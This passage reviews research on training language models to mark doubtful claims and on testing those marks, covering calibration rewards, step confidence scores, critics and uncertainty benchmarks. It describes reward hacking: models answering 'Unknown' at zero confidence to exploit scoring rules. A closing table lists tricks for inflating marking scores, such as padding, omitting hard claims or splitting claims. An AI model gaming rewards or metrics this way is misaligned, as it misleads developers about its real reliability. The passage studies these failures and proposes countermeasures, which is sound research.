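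Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to use this loophole. They trained small models to give one answer and one confidence per question. Qwen2.5-3B got 95% of a set of easy mathematics questions right when rewarded only for correct answers, but almost none when rewarded only with the quadratic or logarithmic score. In some runs with rewards that allow the loophole, models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

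The extra point for a true claim, which 2*pq* − *p*² includes, closes the loophole. An honest attempt then earns *q*², which is above zero whenever the model has any chance of being right. But the two parts need the right weights. If the squared gap counts double, an honest attempt earns *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative when *q* is below 0.5, so the model does better to give up on hard questions. The table shows the share of correct answers when some questions lacked the documents needed to answer them:

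| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared gap | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

A smaller weight on the logarithmic score brought accuracy back to about the level of the first row. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. A developer could penalise overconfidence more heavily to make a model slightly too cautious on purpose.

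LoVeC's reward has the same weakness in theory. Under its published code, a completely false sentence with a score of 0 receives 31.6 points, while a sentence with a 60% chance of being true and a matching score of 6 receives about 28. Yet the trained models did not start writing falsehoods. This may be because the training made only one pass through the data and penalised the models for drifting far from the original model. Longer training with the same reward could be riskier.

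Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found another difficulty, which is that reinforcement learning often compares answers to the same question that contain different claims. Suppose one biography makes only claims that are 90% likely to be true but gives them a confidence of 80%. Under the quadratic rule with the extra point, it averages 0.80 per claim. Another biography includes harder claims that are 60% likely to be true, gives those a confidence of 60%, and scores an average of 0.36 on them. Training will then reinforce the first answer, although the second is better calibrated. Liu and Wang report that squared-gap rewards gave a weak and unstable signal for individual claims, and that rewarding accuracy and calibration together led the model to give high confidence to everything.

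Their method, CURE, trains the two separately. Llama-3.1-8B first lists its claims with a confidence score for each, so the year of Curie's prize and the year of her death get separate scores. It learns to set these scores from preference pairs that have the same claims but different scores and reasoning behind them. A later stage adds 0.4 points for each true claim and deducts 0.6 for each false one, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This stage does not update the words and numbers that express confidence.

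On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. CURE therefore made the biographies more accurate without making the model's confidence a better guide to which claims were false. On FactBench, a more varied set of questions, AUROC improved from 0.541 to 0.667.

### Putting the doubt into words

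Earlier researchers trained models to express doubt in ordinary sentences. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model write answers, then used GPT-4o to split them into claims and check each one. GPT-4o rewrote some of the false claims as admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when she was born", and reassembled each answer. The researchers first trained the model to imitate these revised answers, then trained it on preference pairs built from three versions of each answer. They ranked the version with doubt in place of false claims first, the original second, and a version with doubt in place of true claims last.

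After this training, the average biography by Mistral-7B had 6.5 false claims, down from 27.9, and 12.3 true claims, down from 17.7. It also had 6.3 expressions of doubt. About 81% of these doubts were justified, meaning that the model gave a wrong answer when asked about the same detail directly. Asking the original model to mention its doubts left 22.3 false claims per biography, and many of those doubts were vague, such as a statement that it had no detailed information about someone's early life.

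LoGU mostly produces gaps rather than claims marked as uncertain. From "I am not sure when she was born", the reader learns what is missing but not the year the model would have guessed. The yes-or-no truth label encourages this because it treats a false claim that had a 45% chance of being right the same as a wild guess that was false.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the candidates and attached a degree of confidence to them. They defined a text as calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. To train Llama 2 7B, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a stronger model summarise them. The summaries expressed the frequency of each claim in a phrase such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Llama 2 7B then learned to write such summaries directly.

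In the next stage, the model wrote a paragraph without seeing the trivia question the paragraph would be used to answer. A simulated reader used only the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability, and the reward was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Suppose the correct answer is 1903. If a paragraph on Curie leads the reader to give 1903 a probability of 0.7, the reward is ln 0.7, or −0.36. If the paragraph states 1901 so firmly that 1903 gets only 0.01, the reward is −4.6. Unclear wording also lowers the reward, because the reader can't tell which answer to favour.

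The trained model was better calibrated than a version trained only to be correct, with similar or better accuracy. It also did better on biographies, which were not part of its training. Band and colleagues attribute some of its accuracy on the biographies to less precise claims. The prose is hard to read, though. A biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne moves from "75% confidence" to "50% likelihood" in consecutive sentences. It also gives Ireland and Scotland as his possible birthplaces, but he was born in South Africa.

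### Rewarding the model's own confidence

The target comes from outside the model in all these methods except the first stage of Band and colleagues' training. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly rewarded the model for expressing uncertainty that matched its own confidence, as measured by its self-consistency. That reward does not discourage errors that the model repeats every time.

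For each question, the model writes several answers with a confidence score after every sentence. These answers are also used to measure how consistent each sentence is. The reward depends mainly on how closely the scores match this consistency, and less on correctness, calibration against the truth, and format.

The model must also predict what share of its scores will be close to the measured values, and the accuracy of this prediction is the "metacognitive feedback" in the title. Suppose three of four scores are close, so the true share is 0.75. A prediction of 0.25 has an accuracy of 1 − (0.25 − 0.75)² = 0.75, and a prediction of 0.75 has an accuracy of 1. When an answer's scores are more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies that advantage by 1 plus the accuracy, here 1.75 or 2. Among these answers, those with more accurate predictions therefore have more influence.

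After training on 2,000 short factual questions, the models faced ten sets of tasks. The table gives the average match between stated confidence and self-consistency, where 1 is perfect:

| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without the prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After converting scores to hedging phrases | 0.82 | 0.83 |

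For the last row, another model rewrote the answers using phrases suited to each score, so a developer could change the style of hedging without retraining. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.70 and GPT-5 reached 0.61 with a special prompt, so small models did better than much larger ones on this measure.

Greater faithfulness did not always bring the models' confidence closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues also compared the models' self-consistency with the correctness of their answers, using the Brier score, where lower is better. Adding the prediction worsened Llama's score from 0.20 to 0.26 but improved Qwen's from 0.26 to 0.19.

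### What editions and transcripts could teach

Scholarly editions and volunteer transcripts contain many marked spans. The value of these spans as training examples depends on whether the model is given what the editor saw.

A model that receives a photograph of a papyrus along with the edited text could learn to connect faint or broken strokes with an underdot. It would then mark a letter as uncertain for the same reason the editor did. But editors use underdots inconsistently, so if a project has kept each volunteer's transcription, the level of agreement among volunteers might make a better label. A word that two of three volunteers read the same way could have a target confidence of 2/3.

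Undamaged texts can supply truth labels. A developer can hide some letters, as in the tests of Ithaca, and have the model restore them and state its confidence in each word. The developer can then use a proper scoring rule to score that confidence against the hidden text. The model would learn how often its own restorations fail, which the brackets in a printed edition don't record. It would learn this only for inscriptions, so the developer would have to test whether the skill carries over to modern biographies.

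Training on the edited text alone would teach a model the form of the marks, including how to attach a sign to a few letters, give the size of a gap and distinguish a reading from a restoration. But the marks record the editor's doubts, which may not match how well the model can predict the text. A language model has probably met the restored text of Augustus's *Res Gestae* often enough to complete *[po]tens* with near certainty, yet training would teach it to mark the word. An editor prints a name on an obscure tax receipt without marks if the ink is clear, but a model without the photograph could only guess the name. Training on such examples would encourage the model to leave its guesses unmarked.

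The model would learn to use the marks as a style, like the Classical Chinese model's polite claims of ignorance. When asked about Curie, it might put a question mark after a year because editions often have one there, whether or not it could reliably give the right year.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows a mild form of the problem. They trained Llama-3-8B on examples built from Mistral-7B's errors. After the imitation stage, the share of justified doubts in biographies was almost the same as with examples built from Llama's own errors (69.6% against 69.7%), but the share of plain claims that were true was lower (46.8% against 58.5%). After the preference stage, both measures were two to three points lower with the examples from Mistral's errors. Two language models of similar size probably share many gaps in their knowledge, while an editor's doubts about a papyrus have little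 to do with what a model knows.

A model could therefore first learn how to write the marks by imitating examples from scholarly editions. To learn where the marks belong, it would need claims from its own answers, each with a truth label.

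## Training when only the final answer can be checked

Labelling every claim as true or false takes a lot of work, and labelling the steps of a mathematical proof takes an expert. A final answer is often much easier to check, because a program can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. Researchers have therefore tried using only checks of the final answer to train models to mark doubtful steps.

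The difficulty is that the verdict doesn't show where the mistake is. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give the example of a debate club with 6 German, 5 French and 3 Italian delegates, who sit in a row with each country's delegates together. A model counts the possible arrangements in four steps:

| Step | What the model writes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three national groups can go in 3! = 6 orders | Yes |
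| 2 | Within the groups there are 6! = 720, 5! = 120 and 3! = 6 orders | Yes |
| 3 | 6 × 720 × 120 × 6 = 3,104,400 | No, the product is 3,110,400 |
| 4 | The answer is 3,104,400 | No, it repeats the slip |

The program can detect only that 3,104,400 is wrong. Common forms of reinforcement learning then penalize every token equally, so the two correct steps become less likely along with the incorrect multiplication. Most solutions are much longer than this one. *InT* (2026) reports that in failed solutions, more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step.

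### A confidence score for every step

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model reasons privately and then writes a solution, wrapping each step in a tag that contains a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short reason for it. In one published example, about a rhombus on a hyperbola, it gives the derivation a confidence of 1 but the conclusion 0.95, because the problem's wording might allow another interpretation. Software can highlight every step whose confidence is below a threshold the user chooses.

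Doubtful steps stay in the solution because later steps usually depend on them, and replacing one with "I don't know" would make the rest hard to follow. The private reasoning gets no scores. A model may correctly write there that an earlier step was wrong, and it is unclear whether that sentence should get a high score for being right or a low one because the solution contains an error.

During training, software combines the step scores into a single confidence *p* and applies the quadratic reward, 2*p* − *p*² for a right final answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of combining the scores, multiplying them and taking the lowest. The table shows what each does with a wrong solution of ten steps:

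| Step scores | Product | Reward | Minimum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every step | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.80 | −0.64 |
| 0.11 for one step, 1 for the others | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 0.11 for every step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

If each of the ten steps in a wrong solution is scored at 80%, multiplying the scores gives 11% confidence in the whole solution. That is sensible for a wrong solution, so the model loses almost nothing even though it gave no step a low score. Multiplying would be correct if errors in different steps were independent, but wrong solutions often contain several errors. If the lowest step score is used instead of the product, the model loses 0.64 points for the same scores, and it can avoid that loss only by giving at least one step a low score.

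Neither reward depends on which step the model doubts. In the seating problem, a model that doubted step 1 would get the same reward as one that doubted the multiplication. The minimum also gives the model no reason to keep its other scores high, as the last row shows. Training on many problems does put some indirect pressure on the model to doubt the right steps, because a model that habitually doubts a sound type of step will lose points whenever the final answer is right. But the reward mainly teaches the model to admit that something is wrong, and whether it can locate the error depends on what it can already tell about its own steps.

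### Results on hard mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. GPT-5 judged each step, accepting sound reasoning even if it started from an earlier mistake. The larger models, all of which now have successors, had no special training and followed a prompt asking for step scores.

In the table, "gain" measures how much marking improves the ratio of correct to incorrect steps among those left unmarked. It is a logarithm, calculated across all possible thresholds, and zero means no improvement.

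| Model | Steps correct | Gain | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.019 | 0.719 | 0.130 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-Max | 88.9% | 0.018 | 0.717 | 0.132 | 0.106 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.068 | 0.601 | 0.210 | 0.211 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.9% | 0.029 | 0.676 | 0.294 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 55.8% | 0.027 | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3-4B, product | 49.7% | 0.183 | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.305 |
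| Qwen3-4B, minimum | 53.7% | 0.301 | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

The small model trained with the minimum had the best gain and AUROC. The version trained with the product did better only on the confidence of whole answers, with a calibration error of 0.166 against 0.220.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and o4-mini had lower calibration errors and Brier scores than either trained model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' accuracy, since a model that is confident about everything looks well calibrated if it is nearly always right. The figures support this explanation, because Gemini would have had a Brier score of 0.097, slightly better than its actual 0.104, if it had given every step a confidence of 0.891. The small model would have scored 0.249 by giving every step a confidence of 0.537, about the same as the 0.251 it achieved with the minimum. Its scores rank steps fairly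 well but are no better than a constant as probabilities, so a developer would need to rescale them on checked examples before setting a threshold.

The share of correct steps also fell during training, although the share of correct final answers rose from 29% to 38%. The model may have started to divide its solutions into steps differently.

More importantly, the scores may not locate errors at all. Suppose a model gives every step of a hard problem 0.3 and every step of an easy one 0.9. Its AUROC could be high even though it never singled out a faulty step. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found something similar in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many actions. Hathidara trained an agent to state at each step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had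 more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The BeyondAIME figures do not separate these two abilities. Comparing correct and incorrect steps within the same solution would separate them, and this comparison matters most for marking because the reader sees only one solution.

### Training a separate checker to find the first error

Jia and colleagues directly tested whether this kind of training can locate errors. They trained a separate model, a checker, to read a solution and estimate, after each step, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Their first attempt used the highest of these probabilities as the verdict on the whole solution, which is the counterpart of taking the lowest confidence. It failed because the checker soon gave nearly zero to every step except the last. By the last step it had read the whole solution, so one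 estimate was enough to predict the verdict. Wu and colleagues' scores apply to single steps, which makes this failure less likely with their method, but their reward would not prevent a model from putting all its doubt on the last step.

The remedy was a weighted average that gives every step some weight and gives higher probabilities more. For the seating problem, the finished checker found the bad multiplication, giving error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99. Their plain average is 0.55. With weights proportional to *e* raised to five times each probability, one of the settings Jia and colleagues tried, the average is 0.98.

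On questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology, the checker scored 46.0 out of 100 at finding the first error or recognising that there was none. A checker trained with a label for every step scored 49.5, so whole-solution verdicts were nearly as useful for training as step labels. Both checkers would be unpleasant to use, however, because each raised a false alarm on roughly two thirds of the solutions that had no errors.

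The verdicts in that experiment were also less noisy than those from a real answer check, because they came from step labels, and a solution counted as wrong if any step was wrong. A program that checks only the final answer would pass a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning. Jia and colleagues simulated this on mathematics by replacing a fifth of the correct training solutions with faulty ones labelled as correct. The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

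### Why the critic's running value missed the errors

Wu and colleagues also tried step scores from the critic, which don't require tags. The critic is a second network used in their main training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). At every token, it estimates how much reward the finished answer will earn. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the estimate is the predicted chance that the answer will be right. The critic's estimate at the last token was the best-calibrated measure of whole-answer confidence in their BeyondAIME test, with an error of 0.061.

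Earlier in the solution, the critic's value was little help. It dropped when the model identified a contradiction or resorted to trying cases one by one, but not at the mistake that had caused the contradiction. It rose when the model verified a result, not at the steps that had produced the result. Wu and colleagues explain that the critic learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is.

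This can only be part of the reason, because a serious mistake does lower the chance of a right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, measured that chance by having a model finish the same partial solution many times and counting the successes. The critic was supposed to predict this chance but tracked it poorly. In one case, the chance fell by 99 percentage points when the model falsely wrote that an equation's only solution was *x* = 0, but the critic's estimate rose by 4 points. Over fixed stretches of many solutions, the critic got the direction of change right 50% of the time early in training and 46% at the end, no better than guessing. *SPPO* (2026) also reports that a critic separated right solutions from wrong ones only near the end.

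A redesigned critic by Wang and colleagues got the direction right about 53% of the time, which is still too low for placing marks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a value. In one example, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at the step where the model dismisses a valid solution. A marking system needs this behaviour, but a single example is weak evidence, and writing out reasoning for each estimate takes far more computation.

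Even a perfect critic would miss some errors. If a model usually catches its own arithmetic slips, a slip hardly changes its chance of success, so the critic's value estimate should barely change. Jia and colleagues found that a checker trained on labels from repeated completions scored 27.8 at locating first errors in mathematics, compared with 40.2 for their weighted average.

### A marker while the model is still reasoning

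Guo and colleagues, whose model learned to state a confidence after its answer, also trained Llama-3.1-8B to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right and whether the marker appears:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If the chance of a right answer is *q*, the expected reward is 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2 without a marker and 3.5*q* with one. The two are equal when 3.5*q* = 2, so a marker raises the expected reward when *q* is below about 57%. At 40%, for example, the expected reward is 1.4 with a marker and 0.8 without. At 70%, it is 2.45 with a marker and 2.9 without.

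An earlier version of the reward gave 5, 1, 0 and −1 for the same four outcomes, which put the break-even point at only 20%. Switching to the final values raised the share of wrong answers that had a marker from 61% to 76% on 1,100 test questions, while accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.6%.

The main reward is the same however many markers an answer contains, so Guo and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 points for each marker after the second, up to a total of 2 points. This stops the model from scattering markers everywhere, but it doesn't help the model put them in the right place.

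On six sets of factual questions, marked wrong answers rose from 38.0% to 58.7% of all answers. The paper describes these figures as shares of the wrong answers, but they fit its other numbers only as shares of the total. The shares that matter to a reader follow from the same averages:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of all answers | 18% | 29% |
| Wrong answers that have a marker | 46% | 82% |
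| Right answers that have a marker | 3% | 36% |
| Unmarked answers that are right | 28% | 59% |

The model became much better at flagging its failures, but it also flagged over a third of its correct answers. About four in ten unflagged answers were still wrong. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from formatting, since the untrained model clearly labelled its final answer only 59% of the time and the trained one almost always did.

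The published examples show why position matters. When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the model correctly names Alice Paul and places the marker where it fails to recall her birthplace. When asked when England last won the World Cup, it correctly answers 1966 but adds a marker and a confused remark that the date of the last win is unclear. Each response receives the reward the table assigns to its answer with a marker, and would receive the same reward if the marker were in another sentence. First markers appeared throughout the responses, which rules out a habit of adding one just before the answer but doesn't show that the markers were next to the errors.

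For triggering a search, exact position matters less. When a marker appears, a probe reads the activations around it and decides whether to look for evidence. On development questions, this sent 88% of the wrong answers to a search, compared with 15% for the untrained model. Guo and colleagues then tested the whole process on 2,500 questions:

| Method | Exactly right | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
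| Untrained model, no search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Untrained model, always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier method for deciding when to search | 32.7% | 77% |
| Trained to use the marker | 40.9% | 61% |
| Trained to state confidence after answering | 41.6% | 48% |

Searching every time made the untrained model worse on two of the five datasets, so choosing when to search has a benefit. But the trained models also answer better without any search, so the triggers contribute less than the table suggests. A confidence score after the answer worked slightly better than the marker and needed fewer searches. The marker's main advantage is that a system can act on it before the model has settled on an answer.

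### When the answer is ordinary prose

These methods suit answers in which one bad step makes the result wrong, such as calculations, programs, and questions that need a chain of facts, like the one about Alice Paul. A biography of Marie Curie, by contrast, has no final answer, and an error in the year of her prize doesn't affect whether the statements about her birthplace and marriage are correct.

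In Wu and colleagues' method, a developer could replace the check of the final answer with a verdict on the whole biography. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a response 1 point if a second model finds no contradiction between it and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. Checking the whole response at once made training two to four times faster than checking claim by claim. This training cut the share of false claims in long answers by about 39%. They aimed to reduce errors and did not train the model to mark them.

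Multiplying the scores would then work better than taking the lowest one. Suppose a biography has ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the reward depends on the lowest score, it is highest when that score is 0.60, so the model would learn to cast doubt on a claim that is 95% likely to be true. If the reward depends on the product, the model can give each claim the correct score of 0.95. But errors in biographies are not always independent either. When a model has confused two people, multiplying the scores causes the same problem as it did for the ten steps at 80%.

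The "uncertain" marker would have a similar problem. With twelve such claims, the chance that the biography has no errors is 54%. Marking becomes worthwhile below 57%, so the model would do best to include a marker even though no single claim is doubtful enough to need one. Longer answers would nearly always have markers.

A single reward for the whole answer is also an inefficient way to learn about separate facts. When the prize year is the only error, nine true claims receive the same penalty as the false one. *AnchorCredit* (2026) identifies this problem in structured outputs with several checkable parts, where a reward for the whole response can penalise a part that was right. The undeserved penalties should average out over enough biographies, but a label on the year would give the same information at once. For factual questions, *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) keeps the reward for the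 final answer and adds one for each sentence based on a text corpus. A similar method, or the claim labels that Liu and Wang used, seems worth the effort for independent claims.

The remaining possibility is to train on mathematics and hope that the skill transfers. Wu and colleagues tried this with a model trained to give one confidence score per answer. On the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the original model, so it had learned something general about when it was likely to be wrong. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and was still far too confident, with a calibration error of 0.46. Its Brier score was 0.34, where lower is better; giving every answer a confidence of 0.058 would have scored about 0.05. The test did not cover confidence scores for separate claims, so it gives no evidence that a model trained this way would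 mark the right date in a biography as doubtful.

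## Testing whether the marks are right

Testers need separate measures for four problems that a single score would mix together. A mark may cover the wrong words, such as "Physics" when the error is in the year. Marks may fall on true claims and leave false ones unmarked. If the marks give degrees of doubt, claims marked 70% likely may be right only half the time. And a model may avoid errors by making very few claims.

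### Twenty claims and five marks

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 4 of them are false. The model marks 5 claims, and 3 of those are false.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Plain | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Mark precision, the share of marks that fall on false claims, is 3/5, or 60%. Recall, the share of false claims that have a mark, is 3/4, or 75%. The error rate among plain claims is 1/15, or 6.7%, compared with 20% for the whole answer. Each figure means little without the others:

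| System | Mark precision | Recall | Error rate among plain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 60% | 75% | 6.7% |
| Marks five claims at random (average) | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Marks every claim | 20% | 100% | No plain claims |
| Marks nothing | No marks | 0% | 20% |

A system that marks every claim catches all the errors, but it helps the reader no more than a general warning would. Its precision equals the overall error rate, as it does for random marks. A precision of 60% is good when 20% of the claims are false, because it is three times the error rate. If half the claims were false, 60% would be barely better than chance.

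Perfect precision is also the wrong target. Under the illustrative scores in the discussion of thresholds, a system should mark claims that are 45% to 90% likely to be right. Even with perfect probability estimates, only between 10% and 55% of its marks would fall on false claims.

Those scores can also combine the counts into one total. A plain claim earned 1 point if true and −4 if false, and a marked claim earned 0.6 or −0.5. The model above gets 14 − 4 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 9.7 points. Marking everything gets 7.6, random marks average 1.9 and marking nothing gets 0. The order would change with other values, so a tester should choose them before seeing any results.

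If the model uses two degrees of doubt, the tester counts the true claims at each degree. Suppose 40 of 50 claims marked "probably" are true, and 38 of 50 marked "possibly". The rates are 80% and 76%, a gap that could easily arise by chance, so this test would give no reason to keep both words.

Estimating any of these figures takes far more than one answer. If 3 of 5 marks fall on errors, the true precision could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%. With 100 marks, the margin shrinks to about 10 points either way. In practice the margin is wider, because errors within one answer tend to occur together.

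### Did the mark cover the right words?

The usual score for position is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of characters that both the system and the reference marked by the number that at least one of them marked. In "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901", the reference mark covers the four characters of "1901".

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) uses a more lenient score because human annotators often disagreed about exact boundaries. Its precision is the average share of each proposed span that lies inside a reference span, and its recall is the average share of each reference span that the system covered. F1 combines the two. The last column below applies this score to whole words.

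| Words the system marked | IoU | F1 with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| in 1901 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Physics in 1901 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| The whole sentence | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Nobel Prize | 0 | 0 |

The reader would look up the same fact with either of the first two marks, but IoU drops by almost half.

Averaging over spans also stops long errors from dominating the result. Suppose an answer has a 4-character false date and a 60-character false sentence, and the system marks only the sentence. It has found 94% of the false characters but only half of the errors. A span detection score does not measure the accuracy of the doubt attached to each span, so Zhang and colleagues measured the two separately for SPANUQ.

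### Moving the threshold

A system that scores every claim can place more or fewer marks. If the 20-claim model did so, the results might look like this:

| Claims marked | False claims among them | Claims left plain | Error rate among plain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 75% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 4 | 55% | 0% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the last column (risk) against the one before it (coverage). The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. Like AUROC, the area depends only on the order of the claims, so rescaling the confidence values cannot improve it. When Abbasli and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, Platt scaling, a standard rescaling method, cut the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.013 but left the area at 0.523. A different method, HalluMeasure, had a much worse calibration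 error of 0.242 but a better area of 0.400. For placing marks, a developer would do better to start from HalluMeasure's ordering and then rescale its values.

A tiny area can mislead, however. On TruthfulQA, Abbasli and colleagues' own method had an area of 0.004 with the same model, which looks almost perfect. Its AUROC was 0.181, so it usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. Both figures can be correct only if the test counted very few answers as wrong. Anyone who publishes the area should therefore also give the overall error rate.

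### UNCLE: does the model doubt what it doesn't know?

Two models that write biographies of the same person may choose different facts, which makes their expressions of doubt hard to compare. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the group behind LoGU, addresses this by listing the facts each answer should cover. It contains about 4,000 requests for a paragraph on a person, company, film, disease or astronomical object. For *The Godfather*, the listed facts include the director, release date and running time. The benchmark also has more than 20,000 short questions that cover the same facts one at a time. The reference answers come from Wikidata, a public database.

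Yang and colleagues first asked a model each short question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown to that model. They then had the model write the paragraph and told it to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o picked out the facts the model had expressed doubt about and compared the rest with the reference answers.

The table shows five of the ten models, all from 2023 or 2024:

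| Model | Unknown facts it doubted | Doubts that fell on unknown facts | Known facts it stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 13.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 8.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8% | 40.0% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 41.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0% | 57.8% | 79.9% |

No model expressed doubt about more than 6% of the facts it didn't know. The second column probably makes the models look worse than they were, because a fact counted as known if at least one of five answers was right. A model that gives the right year once and a wrong year four times has good reason to express doubt about the year, but UNCLE would count that doubt as misplaced. It would help to add a middle category for facts that a model may know, as Yang and colleagues suggest.

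After training with LoGU's method, Llama-3-8B expressed doubt about 40.7% of the facts it didn't know, up from 1.1%, but it correctly stated only 57.6% of the facts it knew, down from 81.6%. The combined score, which adds the two kinds of success and divides by all facts, rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%. These figures imply that, for every 100 facts, the model expressed about 15 more justified doubts and made about 15 fewer correct statements.

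UNCLE may overstate that loss for a system that uses marks. It puts "1903, though I'm not sure" and "I don't know the year" in the same category, without checking whether the year is right. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a model detects gaps in its knowledge, but not how much useful information its marked claims contain.

Tests on short answers are a poor substitute for tests on paragraphs. After training on short answers alone, Llama-3-8B expressed uncertainty about 38.6% of the unknown facts in short answers but only 13.4% in paragraphs.

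### Mu-SHROOM and its successor: where is the error?

Mu-SHROOM, a public contest held in 2025, asked entrants to mark which characters were false in finished answers by language models in 14 languages. The organisers reported strong disagreement among the human annotators whose marks served as the reference. Its 2026 successor used questions about images but kept the character-level scoring. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams took part, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The best systems reached an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.51.

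The answers came from SHEEP, a dataset described in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026). Three people marked each answer. Their instructions were to select the minimum text that would have to change, and to ignore phrases like "it seems" and judge the claim itself.

The annotators still marked very different amounts of text. One French answer says that a black sheep is grazing and that its lowered head shows this. All three annotators classed the content as invented, but one marked the entire answer, another marked two long stretches and the third four shorter ones. The IoU between pairs of annotators ranges from 0.54 to 0.66.

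The contest's IoU counts a character as false if even one annotator marked it, so in the sheep example the reference covers the whole answer. A system that marked only the words for "grazing on the grass" would score 0.09, even though it followed the instruction to mark as little as possible.

The second main score is a rank correlation between the system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. Halving every probability would therefore leave the score unchanged, although Vázquez and colleagues describe it as rewarding well-calibrated confidence. The score also measures agreement with annotators, who may all miss the same error. Developers who want to show readers a percentage need a separate calibration test.

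Small differences between systems mean little. TÜRKSAT's system led the English ranking by type of error, but when Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test questions, it placed anywhere from 1st to 10th in 95% of the samples.

SHEEP also offers a way to keep a test useful after the models that produced its answers are out of date. Besides 18,400 answers from five models, it has 1,600, counting translations, that each contain one error planted by a person. Annotators agreed more about the type of error in these, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 for randomly chosen model answers. When Mickus and colleagues had ten models judge the texts, the results on the human-written ones correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with the results on each source model's answers.

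Planted errors may be easier to recognise, though. Gemma 3 gave an acceptable label to 66% of the human-written texts and between 46% and 57% of the texts from each model, so a test should include both kinds.

### Good scores from bad marks

Training or selecting a model on these measures may produce one that scores better without helping the reader. The table shows what several tricks would achieve on the same 20 claims.

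| What the model does | Effect on the score | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 obvious true claims | Error rate among plain claims falls from 6.7% to 2.9% | Count only informative claims, once each |
| Omits eight hard claims, including all four false ones | No errors remain, but four true claims are gone | Report how many required facts the answer covers |
| Splits one marked false claim into three | Precision rises from 60% to 71%, recall from 75% to 83% | Give each fact one vote, however many pieces it is in |
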